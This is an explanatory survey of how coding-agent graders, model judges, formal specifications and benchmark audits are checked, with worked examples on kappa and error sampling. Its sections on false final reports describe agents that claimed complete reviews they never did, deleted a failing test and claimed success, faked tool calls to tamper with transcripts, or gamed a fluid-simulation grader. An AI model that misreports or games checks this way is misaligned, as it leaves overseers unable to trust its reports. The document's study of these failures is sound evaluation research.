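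The main defence is to make the judge look for evidence that the agent can't produce just by writing well. The interactive judge uses its recording, and the sudo L7 grader has to cite files, commands or moments in the transcript. Narrow criteria also help, because a claim that the code is "production-ready" might raise a single overall score but isn't evidence that the bakery's order form rejects an empty order.

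A judge may also make the same mistakes as the agent it grades. Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten coding agents on chains of 20 requests, each building on the last. The agents usually considered a request finished once their own tests passed, even if those tests had missed a mistake, and they rarely found the mistake later. When asked whether an implementation was correct, they were right only 53% of the time.

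The two Qwen judges agreed with each other more closely than with people. Assuming no ties, their correlations imply that they both put the same three pairs of models in the wrong order. Someone who compared only the two judges would have taken their agreement as a sign that they had ordered those pairs correctly.

Defenders of model judges can reply that a rubric supplies the knowledge a model lacks. In one sudo L7 task, a user asks an agent to fix a typo in a server configuration file. Deploying that one-line change could replace the load balancer, which distributes traffic among the servers. A model judge might never notice this on its own, but if the rubric requires the agent to warn about the replacement, the judge only has to look for the warning.

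This is a strong reply for mistakes that the engineer foresaw, so the 53% figure doesn't apply directly to a judge with a good rubric. But the rubric doesn't help the judge when an agent makes a mistake the engineer didn't foresee. SWE-Together is more vulnerable to this problem because a model also writes the rubric, although it can consult the original solution.

### False final reports

Coding agents finish by telling the user what they did, and a judge that trusts this report can pass work that was never done. Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to measure how often these reports are misleading. They asked 12 models to review sets of documents or code in five scenarios, such as a security audit, and to say how they had chosen what to review. All the files fit into each model's context window. A program then checked the transcripts and counted a file as opened if the agent saw even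 one line unique to that file.

In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the reports from those runs with the list of opened files and classified 52.8% as falsely claiming a complete review, 27.5% as not mentioning the gap, and 19.6% as disclosing it. For every model, most reports from incomplete runs were misleading, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

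Agents that skipped files missed more of the defects that the researchers had planted. Those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted that they had skipped files missed even more (76.8%), but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

These rates shouldn't be applied to coding in general. The researchers used only five scenarios, which they designed to make thorough reviewing hard because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mainly with Claude Opus, which may have counted against Claude models. Serious cases seem much less common in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions. In one session, an agent reported that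 it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one it couldn't get to work.

When agents report falsely on their work, they mostly overstate how much they completed. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with records of their work and found nine that the records contradicted. In all nine, the agent claimed to have completed the task. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted partial completion or failure. A judge can therefore usually believe such admissions and should focus on checking claims of success.

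Such a check has to go beyond the tests the agent chose to run. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to add dropdown menus to a web page. It changed one form, saw the project build without errors and reported that all changes were in place, although other controls on the same page still used plain text boxes. A judge could have caught the missing menus by opening the page, but not by reading only the report and the build log.

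Judges that reward convincing reports may also be teaching agents to write them. Smyth and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for their results but didn't test it. They note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful.

FrontierCode grades only the patch, so an agent's report can't raise the score, but lying in it doesn't lower the score either. The sudo L7 grader compares the report with the transcript and the code, and truthful reporting is required to pass 48 of the 60 tasks. In one task, an agent had to make the fraud labels in a dataset trustworthy. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more of the problems than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but it failed because it said it had fixed the labelling while known problems remained. Sonnet described its smaller repair accurately and said what it couldn't fix without the real data. A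 user who relies on the report may well prefer Sonnet's attempt. But because the sudo L7 pass rate partly measures honesty, a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean worse software.

A transcript is useful evidence only if the agent can't alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's account of agents that expected a grader to read their transcripts and tried to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs that agents had faked tool calls, the entries that record their actions.

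## Can machine-checked proof replace tests?

Tests check only a sample of inputs, whereas a proof can cover every input. Someone first writes a specification, which states in a formal language what the program must do. A programmer or coding agent then writes the program and a proof that it always meets the specification. A proof checker examines each step of the proof and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

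### A contract for sorting

Here is a specification for a function that sorts whole numbers, in Dafny, a programming language with its own checker:

```
method Sort(items: seq<int>) returns (result: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |result| ==> result[i] <= result[j]
  ensures multiset(result) == multiset(items)
```

Each `ensures` line specifies a property the result must have. The first requires that no number come before a smaller one. The second requires that the result contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Without the second line, the checker would accept a program that always returns an empty list, and the proof would be correct, because an empty list is in order.

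Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, use a search function to show how a short proof can cover lists of any length. The function goes through a list from the start, looking for a number. Its author adds a loop invariant, a fact that stays true throughout the search. Here, the invariant is that none of the items passed so far is the number. The checker confirms that this is true at the start, when the function has passed nothing, and that each step keeps it true, so it must still be true when the search ends, however long the list is.

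Rice's theorem does not rule out a machine-checked proof that a particular program meets its specification. A sound checker never accepts a program that violates the specification, but it may reject a correct one if the proof is missing or too hard to complete.

### From a bug report to a specification

Few bug reports are as precise as the sorting contract. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used agents to write formal specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One task involves a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib that cuts off part of a histogram. The specification requires the plot's bounds to contain every point, and at least one point to touch each side. Without the second requirement, an enormous, mostly empty plot would pass.

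The process has four main steps:

1. An agent reads the issue, the old code, the reference solution and the hidden tests, then writes a specification for the functions that matter.
2. It rewrites the repaired code and the buggy code in the checker's language. The repaired version must pass the checker and the buggy version must fail.
3. For existing functions that the repair calls but doesn't change, it writes axioms, which are assumptions that the checker accepts without proof. Test programs then run the real functions to look for violations.
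4. Other agents attack the specification, and any successful attack sends it back for revision.

The researchers did this in three formal languages. Nagini adds contracts to Python, and Velvet is a small programming language inside the proof system Lean. Both leave most of the reasoning to an automatic solver. The third language is Lean itself, in which an agent writes the proof and Lean's small core checks it. Nagini needed 264 axioms across the 500 tasks and Lean only 3, because Lean can often define an existing function or prove a result that holds whatever the function does. For comparison, the researchers also wrote a version in structured English, which has no proof checker.

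In all three formal versions, the proof is about a model of the changed functions, not the repository's own code. To check whether the model and the code behave alike, the researchers ran both on generated inputs, usually at least 100,000 per task. They found no disagreements, but this check is itself a test, so it can't rule out disagreements on inputs they didn't try.

### Attacking a specification

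The attacking agents try to write wrong programs that the checker accepts. The researchers also require each specification to reject at least 80% of the mutants for its task. Overall, the specifications rejected 99% of the mutants.

One task was to make a one-line fix to Django. When a user deletes an object from the database, Django should also clear the object's identifier in memory, but one fast route skipped this. An attack showed that an early specification accepted two wrong programs. Both read the database's own record of deletions, which in practice would need an extra query that the project's tests forbid. The researchers rewrote the specification so that programs couldn't read those records.

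The researchers then recorded 20 attacks on the new version, and the checker accepted one, a program that cleared the identifier before the deletion and restored it if the deletion failed. They turned this program into a patch, which passed all the hidden tests, so they counted it as a correct alternative.

Across SWE-bench Verified and the Python part of SWE-Bench Pro, the checkers needed 8.4 hours to verify the finished specifications and 87 hours to attack them by running trial programs against them. The specifications have survived many attacks, but a new attack could still succeed.

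### What the proofs add to the score

SWE-Proof adds proof to the existing grader and keeps the tests. In its strictest settings, an agent submits both a patch and a model of the code. The patch must pass the hidden tests, and the model must pass the proof checker. Three AI judges then decide by majority vote whether the patch and the model behave alike.

The researchers evaluated one model, Claude Opus 4.8:

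| What the agent gets | What it must pass | Nagini | Velvet | Lean | Structured English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The issue | Tests | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| The issue and the repair's location | Tests | 88.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| The issue, and writes its own specification | Tests | 85.6% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 84.2% |
| The issue, and writes its own specification | Tests and further checks | 84.0% | 85.4% | 84.6% | 57.2% |
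| The issue and location, and writes its own specification | Tests and further checks | 92.0% | 91.8% | 89.6% | 64.6% |
| A finished specification | Tests | 96.2% | 94.0% | 95.2% | 97.8% |
| A finished specification | Tests and further checks | 95.0% | 94.0% | 93.6% | 80.0% |

The first two rows show the same single run in every column because those agents used no specification. For the formal languages, the further checks are the proof and the judges. For structured English, another model instead searched for inputs on which the patch fails but the reference solution works.

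Writing a specification didn't help the agent fix more issues, but receiving a finished one raised its score by about ten points. Learning where to make the repair accounted for about a third of the gain in the main results and nearly two thirds in four repeated runs with Nagini.

The proof seems to have contributed little to the gain. The English specification, which could not be used for proof, produced the highest score on the hidden tests. The agents that wrote the specifications had seen the reference solution and the tests, so a specification could include details that the issue left unspecified.

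On the larger tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, formal specifications didn't help. The agent passed 61.2% of 242 tasks without help, between 55.8% and 59.9% with a formal specification, and 73.1% with an English one. Ma, Mikek and colleagues suggest that the formal specifications focused the agent on the central part of a change at the expense of the rest.

The paper's main evidence against tests is a search for faults in patches that had passed them. A model found inputs that exposed faults in about 31.5% of these patches (26.8% of all 500 tasks), a somewhat higher share than other studies found. Because the search ran new tests, it shows that the hidden tests are incomplete, but not that only a proof could have caught the faults. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the search was run on the unaided patches. It had not been, according to a passage in the appendix, but a table lists it as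 complete.

The researchers conclude that formal specifications close this gap and English ones don't. But the formal submissions were checked with a proof checker, while the English ones were searched for faults. Nobody ran that search on patches whose models had passed the checker, so the experiment can't show how many faults it would have found in them.

### A correct proof of too little

In another Django task, a form crashes when a user enters an enormous year. Claude Opus 4.8 extended an existing error handler to catch this crash too. Its specification required a fallback result for any date Django can't represent, and the checker accepted the proof on the first attempt.

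The patch still failed the hidden tests, which require the text "0-0-0" for an oversized year. The patch returned "1234567821345678-1-1". The agent's specification didn't define the fallback text, so both outputs satisfied it, and no further work on the proof could have exposed the difference.

The same thing often happened when the agent only had to write a specification and a program that met it. In each of four runs with Nagini, the program met the agent's own specification in at least 499 of 500 tasks. But model judges that could see the reference solution accepted only 46% of the specifications in Nagini, 60% in Velvet and 61% in Lean. The most common fault was leaving out some of the behaviour the issue required.

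The judges that gave these verdicts were models, although they could run the proof checker and test axioms on the real code. Across the four Nagini runs, they accepted the specification every time for 24% of tasks, never for 28%, and in some runs but not others for almost half.

Models trained to write better proofs can still produce patches that fail tests. Ma, Zhang and colleagues trained models with rewards based on the proof checker's reports, and penalized any program that changed the specification or assumed what it was supposed to prove. Their best system proved every held-out program in the SWE-Proof test. When an agent also had to repair the repository, its patches passed the hidden tests for only 72.5% of issues, up from 59.6% before training.

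### When the benchmark's own specifications are wrong

Specifications written by human experts can be faulty too. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adapts 161 short exercises from HumanEval for Lean. A model first has to write a specification from an English description and prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification. It then has to write a program and prove that it meets the reference. *CLEVER* words its specifications so that a model can't copy the program from them.

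*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used three coding agents to audit the CLEVER benchmark and found arguable errors in 80 of its 161 reference specifications. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. Fifteen specifications used "and" where they needed "if". For example, no program can satisfy "the list has items and the result is the largest" when the list is empty, whereas "if the list has items, the result is the largest" allows any result in that case.

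Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty specifications. The agents proved programs correct against many of the others, especially when the error made the specification weaker. Comparing two specifications exposed errors better but also caused false rejections. In 13 tasks, the description had more than one reasonable reading, and no agent's specification matched the reference. CLEVER's rule also treats two specifications as equivalent if no program can satisfy either of them.

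These faults made agents look much weaker than they were. In the original evaluation, agents completed only 1 of the 161 tasks. In the audit, the best agent completed 59 under the same scoring rule, though it used newer models and had more time. When it could use its own specification, it completed 151 of the 157 tasks that were otherwise sound. The 151 include tasks whose specifications the agent itself judged valid, although Sosso and colleagues inspected its work.

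In *VERINA*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) also ask models to write code, specifications and proofs in Lean. Their benchmark first tries to prove that a model's specification agrees with the reference. Sosso and colleagues report that this attempt rarely gives an answer, and that VERINA relies on tests when it doesn't. So even in a benchmark built around proof, whether a specification is judged correct can depend on tests.

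### Where proof fits

Most specifications describe what a program computes, so they don't distinguish between programs that compute the same thing. This makes maintainability hard to specify, since keeping code maintainable often means moving, renaming or simplifying it without changing its results. For reasons like this, Ma, Mikek and colleagues couldn't build formal versions of 22 of the 266 Python tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Sixteen of those tasks only involve moving or renaming code, such as renaming six commands in a web browser.

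Appearance is as hard to specify for a proof as for a test. It might be easy to prove that the bakery's website meets a narrow rule, such as a minimum text size, but the page could still be ugly.

Even for numerical code, an issue report can omit the behavior that the hidden tests require. In one scikit-learn task, a function returns a list of probability thresholds, and the first can be greater than 1. The user who reported this suggested capping the values at 1. The maintainers set the first value to infinity instead, and the hidden tests require that. SWE-Proof's specification has to require infinity as well, so it rejects the repair that the user suggested. The researchers kept the task and recorded that its specification reveals more than the issue does.

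Proof is most useful when the requirement is much simpler than the program. A fast sorting program can be long and intricate, but its specification has only two requirements. For the shop's discount, the specification would be almost the same line as the code. If the programmer misunderstood whether shipping counts towards the $100, the same mistake could easily appear in both.

Proof is also well suited to checking a rewrite that should only make a program faster, because the old version can serve as the specification. Any bugs in the old version would then become part of the specification, so someone still has to decide which of them to keep.

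On the bakery's website, a machine-checked proof could cover the rule that no customer can open another customer's order. The owner can state that rule without describing the code, and a single missed case could expose someone's address.

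## How can a grader itself be checked?

Tests, model judges and formal specifications can all be wrong, so anyone who relies on a grader needs some way to measure its mistakes. The basic method is to give it submissions with a known right verdict. For the shop that wants 10% off every order above $100, a small set might be:

| Submission | Right verdict | What a wrong verdict exposes |
|---|---|---|
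| The reference solution | Pass | A broken environment, or tests that don't fit the task |
| The original code, with no discount | Fail | Tests that never check the requested change |
| A near-miss that subtracts a flat $15 | Fail | False acceptance |
| A correct solution that computes `total - total / 10` | Pass | False rejection |
| Any of these, graded again | Same as before | Verdicts that depend on chance or timing |

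A person then checks every unexpected verdict, because the label may be wrong, as it was for the mutant that rounded half a cent down.

A grader that passes everything gets three of the five rows right, so running only correct solutions proves little. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), where agents program video-game rules, the original criteria accepted the correct solutions but also 127 of 666 mutants, which revealed 24 missing checks in 19 of the 36 tasks. The do-nothing row catches cruder faults. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark.

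The fourth row is the hardest to fill, since someone has to think of a different design and be sure that it is correct. Gorinova and colleagues argue that graders built from one reference solution are fair only if the task leaves the agent no real choice of design. Researchers often use an easier test instead, such as renaming things in the reference solution. *ALIAS* did this for its behaviour-based grader, and warns that the test shows little about how the grader treats correct answers with a different structure.

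Grading the same work twice is an easy check, and graders differ widely in how consistent they are. *GameEngineBench* (2026) regraded all 1,210 submissions with compiled tests and reproduced every verdict. The model judge of MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for agents that use outside tools, changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when given the same input twice, even at the setting meant to minimize randomness.

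### The gates in Veritas

In *Veritas*, Zhang and colleagues turned this procedure into five gates, which they used to decide which official verdicts they could trust:

1. The official grader accepts the reference solution.
2. It accepts some of the prepared submissions and rejects others.
3. If the researchers delete one check from the grader, at least one submission exposes the deletion. Otherwise the submissions are too few or too similar to test that check.
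4. A person examines every mismatch between the intended verdict and the actual one, and attributes it to the submission or to the grader.
5. Three runs give the same verdicts.

For τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, each near-miss was the reference solution with one step removed or one value slightly changed. Each correct alternative added something harmless, such as an extra look-up. The official grader handled everything correctly on 89 of 146 tasks. On 33 others it rejected an empty run but accepted at least one near-miss, and on average it caught only 53% of a task's near-misses. In the remaining 24 tasks, the reference solution makes no change to the database, so an empty run passes the database comparison. In 23 of these, the grader checks nothing else.

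SWE-bench Verified did far better, with 138 of 140 tasks passing. The other two were SymPy tasks whose verdicts changed between runs. Zhang and colleagues gave each grader the reference solution, an empty patch and, where possible, the reference solution with one added line missing. They didn't include a correct solution built in a different way, so the gates couldn't have caught the unfair tests that audits found in 16% to 23% of the benchmark. For example, the tests for pylint-4551 require a function name that isn't in the issue, yet they could pass every gate.

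Zhang and colleagues call certification necessary but not sufficient. They skipped the third and fifth gates on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and on TB-Science, a similar benchmark for scientific work. They also dropped 33 of 66 Terminal-Bench tasks because the environment didn't build or the reference solution didn't pass there. They attribute these failures to their own setup and don't count them as defects.

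*SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark about security flaws, strictly limits how a task that fails its checks can be repaired, because it is tempting to change whatever is easiest. The reference solution must score exactly 100, and a mutant, which is a copy with any of the declared flaws, must score at most 80. An automatic repair stage has up to ten rounds to fix a task that fails either check, but it may not weaken the tests or alter the reference solution to suit outdated mutants. Tasks that still fail are discarded.

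### Measuring agreement

For many submissions, nobody knows the right verdict in advance, so people have to label a sample. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, works through a case in which two raters label the same 100 items. Suppose one rater is the grader and the other is a human reviewer:

| | Reviewer passes | Reviewer fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader passes** | 85 | 5 |
| **Grader fails** | 5 | 5 |

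The grader and the reviewer agreed on 90 of the 100 submissions, but the grader passed five of the ten that the reviewer found to be bad. A grader that passed everything would also have agreed with this reviewer 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. Let *p*ₒ be the observed agreement, and let *p*ₑ be the agreement expected if each rater kept the same pass rate but handed out verdicts at random. Then:

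*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here both raters pass 90% of submissions, so by chance they would both pass a submission 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Expected agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. For the grader that passes everything, expected agreement equals the observed 90%, so kappa is 0. If the reviewer passed everything too, the formula would divide zero by zero, and the verdicts would give no evidence of whether either rater can tell good work from bad.

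Kappa still depends on the mix of good and bad submissions. The grader in the table passes half of all bad work and fails about 6% of good work. If only one submission in 100 were bad, the same error rates would produce 94% agreement with the reviewer but a kappa of only about 0.13. Jarmak warns against comparing kappas from samples with different mixes, and says that no single threshold makes labels trustworthy.

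Human graders also need to agree with one another before a model is checked against them. If two experts apply a rubric differently, a model that matches one of them may have copied that expert's personal habit.

### Which verdicts to review

A single agreement figure, whether a percentage or a kappa, combines false acceptances, which can let bugs reach customers, with false rejections, which waste good work. Evaluators should report the two rates separately because the errors have different consequences and because correcting a score requires both rates. They should also review a sample of passes to find false acceptances and a sample of failures to find false rejections.

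Suppose a grader passes 600 of 1,000 submissions. Reviewers check 50 of the passed submissions and find 5 that are wrong, then check 50 of the failed ones and find 10 that are correct. At those rates, about 60 of the passed submissions are wrong and about 80 of the failed ones are correct, so about 620 submissions are correct overall and 380 are wrong. The false acceptance rate is 60/380, or 16%, and the false rejection rate is 80/620, or 13%.

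Random sampling works badly when defects are rare. Jarmak imagines 1,000 submissions, of which 950 are routine passes, 30 are borderline and 20 have clear defects. A random sample of 100 would contain about two clear defects, so a single miss would change the estimated detection rate by 50 percentage points. Sampling 40 of the routine passes and all or most of the borderline and defective submissions gives a much better estimate, as long as the evaluator reweights the results before calculating an overall figure. The sample still needs routine passes because reviewers who look only at cases flagged by some automatic check will miss every mistake that the checks share.

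A grader may make errors even if a check of its grades finds none. A grader that errs 3% of the time has about a 6% chance of getting through 90 independent checks without a mistake, so a clean run of 90 can't rule out an error rate of about 3%. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible error rate after a clean run is 3 divided by the number of checks, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 checks without a mistake.

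The grader in *ALIAS* rejected all 105 mutants, which by this rule is compatible with a false acceptance rate of nearly 3%. The real uncertainty is larger because the mutants came from only 54 tasks, and results for mutants from the same task may be correlated. The researchers also kept only mutants whose faults the checking software had already exposed, and they describe this as the easy direction.

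A grader can also judge every test case correctly because its developers adjusted it until it did. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, where agents have to rebuild scientific programs from examples of their inputs and outputs, and a grader compares the new program's outputs with the original's. The researchers refined the grader until it judged 35,873 prepared outputs correctly, then tested it on 1,200 new ones without changing it further. It accepted 3 of 800 invalid outputs and rejected 6 of 400 valid ones.

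Those rates are low (0.4% and 1.5%), but the grader wrongly rejected a quarter of the valid three-dimensional shapes in the audit (6 of 24). These were the only false rejections, and in each case the shape's surface was correct but divided into triangles differently.

Finally, two people judged 200 of the outputs without seeing the intended labels or the grader's verdicts. They agreed on 192 and settled their differences on the other eight. By their final judgments, 100 outputs were valid and 100 were invalid, and the grader was wrong about two of each. With two errors in 100, the true error rate for each group could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. The intended labels were also wrong on four of the 200, so even a submission built to be wrong needs checking. The audit's main limit is that the researchers made its outputs by altering correct ones, and real agents may fail in other ways.

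### When separate solutions agree against the grader

Evaluators who see a failure tend to blame the agent. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded how often this was a mistake. In their benchmark, ReviveBench, agents must restore old software that no longer runs and build industrial programs, such as a circuit simulator, from specifications. While building and auditing the benchmark, the researchers found 28 defects in their own graders. Of these, 24 made graders reject correct work and 2 made them accept incorrect work. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case.

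When separately written solutions agree with one another but not with the grader, the researchers now suspect the grader or something else in the benchmark. In an accounting task, three models produced identical foreign-currency figures, which the grader rejected because the reference answer used a scale factor that the specification never defined. In another task, three models produced identical logs that ran one step ahead of the reference, and a worked example in the specification confirmed that the models were right. The reference program had generated the expected answers, so the researchers recommend working out some answers by hand.

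Identical failures across one model's runs can also point to a defect in the grader. Claude Opus 5 scored 29 out of 31 on a drawing program at each of five effort settings, and failed the same two operations each time. Defects in the grader had caused both failures, and all five runs scored 31 after the repair.

Agreement is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish which answer is right. In one case, four solutions agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was correct. The benchmark's generator had repaired a shape with crossing edges before measuring it, but the grader hadn't, so the two used different definitions of area. Models can also share a misunderstanding, as the two Qwen judges seem to have done when they put the same pairs of models in the wrong order.

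Liu and colleagues added a check that needs no submissions from agents. They solved every case by the method the specification prescribes and recorded how accurate the result was. For four tolerances, the prescribed method wasn't accurate enough to pass, so an agent that followed the instructions perfectly would have failed.

The more serious of the two false acceptances was in a task to simulate fluid flow. One 134-line program contained no simulation and instead evaluated formulas printed in the specification and reported a measure of its own error as zero. After the researchers renamed one output label, the program passed every check, because the grader read the reported error instead of calculating it. The three strongest models had written real simulations, but the grader didn't require one, so the researchers withdrew an earlier claim based on those scores.

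The ratio of 24 to 2 probably depends partly on where the researchers looked, so it doesn't show that such graders rarely accept bad work. A wrong pass usually looks like a success, so people are less likely to investigate it than a surprising failure.

### Can agents write graders?

Most requests to coding agents come without a grader, and writing one by hand is slow. Zhang and colleagues tested whether an agent could write the grader instead. They gave the agent the task and the starting environment, but no reference solution, official tests or submissions. They then ran the agent's grader on submissions that the official grader had already judged.

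They used the same model, GLM-5.2, in seven ordinary harnesses and in their own, Veritas. Veritas adds a list of the evidence that the grader will receive, a searchable library of rules that a task may leave unstated, and nine principles for writing graders. They measured agreement with kappa and counted a missing verdict as a wrong one:

| Benchmark | Seven ordinary harnesses | Veritas |
|---|---|---|
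| τ²-bench | 0.16 to 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.40 to 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | −0.04 to 0.39 | 0.47 |
| TB-Science | −0.20 to 0.47 | 0.55 |

The choice of harness mattered a great deal, often because the agent never delivered a working grader. On Terminal-Bench, graders from a harness called pi agreed best with the official verdicts when they gave a verdict (kappa 0.67). But they gave none for 67 of 189 submissions, which lowered pi's overall kappa to 0.05.

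The evidence that Veritas beats the best ordinary harness is weaker. Its lead on τ²-bench is 0.06, while two runs of Claude Code with identical settings differed by 0.08. The researchers also developed Veritas on the τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks in the table, though not on the other two benchmarks. With GPT-5.6-sol as the model, OpenAI's harness did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks where the two could be compared.

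In one TB-Science task, an agent must write a program that locates damage in a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The environment contains a placeholder program that always returns the plate's centre. An ordinary harness produced a grader that ran the program on signals from an undamaged plate and checked that the answer lay on the plate, so the placeholder passed. The Veritas grader altered the signals to imitate damage at three chosen points, so the correct answers were known and the placeholder failed.

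The graders that the agents did deliver mostly erred by being too strict. On Terminal-Bench, the Veritas graders rejected 97% of empty runs and 89% of deliberately damaged solutions, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Extra information could make this worse. On τ²-bench, an agent given the evidence list and the rule library without the writing principles wrote more checks, which rejected correct work more often. Its kappa was 0.25, compared with 0.79 when the principles were included and 0.56 with no additions at all.

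When agents write tests for code that already works, they make the opposite mistake and write tests that are too weak. *SWE Atlas* (2026) describes how GPT-5.4 tested a function that processes incoming mail. Its test used messages that the program had already seen, for which the correct result is 0, so a mutant that only returns 0 also passed. The difference probably comes from whether the agent can see working code. If it can, it can drop any test that the code fails, but nothing warns it when a test is too weak. If it can't, it has to guess the expected result, and a wrong guess makes the test reject correct work. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) finds that agents struggle to write strong test suites even when given specifications with a median length of 5,000 words.

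All the kappas in *Veritas* measure agreement with the official graders, which the researchers first screened with their gates. If an official grader is too lenient in a way the gates missed, a stricter and better grader gets a lower kappa for disagreeing with it. Most of the submissions were also artificial, such as reference solutions with a piece missing, and real attempts may be harder to judge.

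### What publishers are asked to disclose

Buyers and other researchers can't run these checks on a benchmark they can't see, so they depend on what its publisher reports. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every published score would come with:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and which tasks they removed
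- any names or other details that the tests require but the task doesn't state
- what the publisher did to limit leaked solutions
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

Ganhotra would apply the rule to companies' private benchmarks too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE but didn't describe the benchmark's contents or how it had been checked. OpenAI's audits of the public benchmarks don't fully meet the standard either, because OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task, so nobody else can calculate a score on the sound tasks alone. Liu would add to the standard the share of runs that the grader judged, the grader's version, and a list of the verdicts that change between versions.

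Zhu et al. drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), using their own experience, published advice and known faults. Its 43 items are in three parts, which cover whether only an agent with the intended skill can solve a task, whether a pass indicates success, and what the publisher discloses. For instance, according to UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, a benchmark with a model judge should provide evidence of the judge's accuracy, consistency and agreement with people.

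The checklist's creators applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had shortcuts or impossible tasks, seven had unreliable verdicts and eight did not disclose known problems. One of the ten, SWE-Lancer, stored its tests where an agent could overwrite them. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33%.

Some builders now assess their own work against the list. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) does so and names its lack of a human baseline as the main gap. General practice seems poorer. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they describe their evaluations. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for four older kinds of benchmark. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so the figures are rough. Ghaderi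 also points out that disclosure doesn't make a result correct. A full description does, however, give others a chance to notice a bad grader.

### What checking costs

Some checks need little more than computer time. Anyone with the reference solutions can run them through the grader, submit empty patches and repeat the grading. Programs can also generate many solutions that are almost correct. It takes more work to decide whether the grader or the label is right when they disagree, and to write correct solutions that are designed differently from the reference. SWE-Bench Pro's maintainers needed about two hours of an engineer's time for each suspicious task.

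Agents can reduce this work by finding suspicious places. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) built an auditing agent in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* because human annotators can't reliably catch faults such as hidden dependencies in complex tasks. Zhang and colleagues had an agent read about 43,000 lines of grading code from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks. It reported 723 possible defects. A second agent tried to refute each one, and 158 survived. The researchers could turn 70 of those into submissions, of which 36 confirmed the defect and 2 refuted it. Most of the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks in the researchers' environment.

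Even so, the 36 confirmed cases exposed faults in 27 of 82 tasks. One grader compared only totals, so it gave full marks to a program that assigned every transaction to an "unknown customer". The refuted reports were mostly exaggerations or complaints about intended behaviour, so a team that accepted every report without testing it would have made unnecessary changes to many sound graders.

Measuring the error rates precisely costs more. Showing that a rate is below 1% takes 300 reviews. If each review takes 15 minutes, at the $50 to $150 an hour that METR paid developers, the reviews would cost $3,750 to $11,250 for each of the two rates. That expense is easy to justify for a score that companies use to choose a product, but not for a small internal comparison in which one agent is far ahead.

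Checking can also improve training enough to justify the effort. Li and colleagues, with their two builders, spent about 336 hours turning 500 scientific programs into 3,000 tasks. Training on successful attempts at those tasks raised a model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 47.9% to 53.6%. When they left out the check on reference outputs, they got 3,348 tasks, but 8% were invalid, and the trained model scored only 48.3%. Differences in the amount of training may explain part of the lower score.
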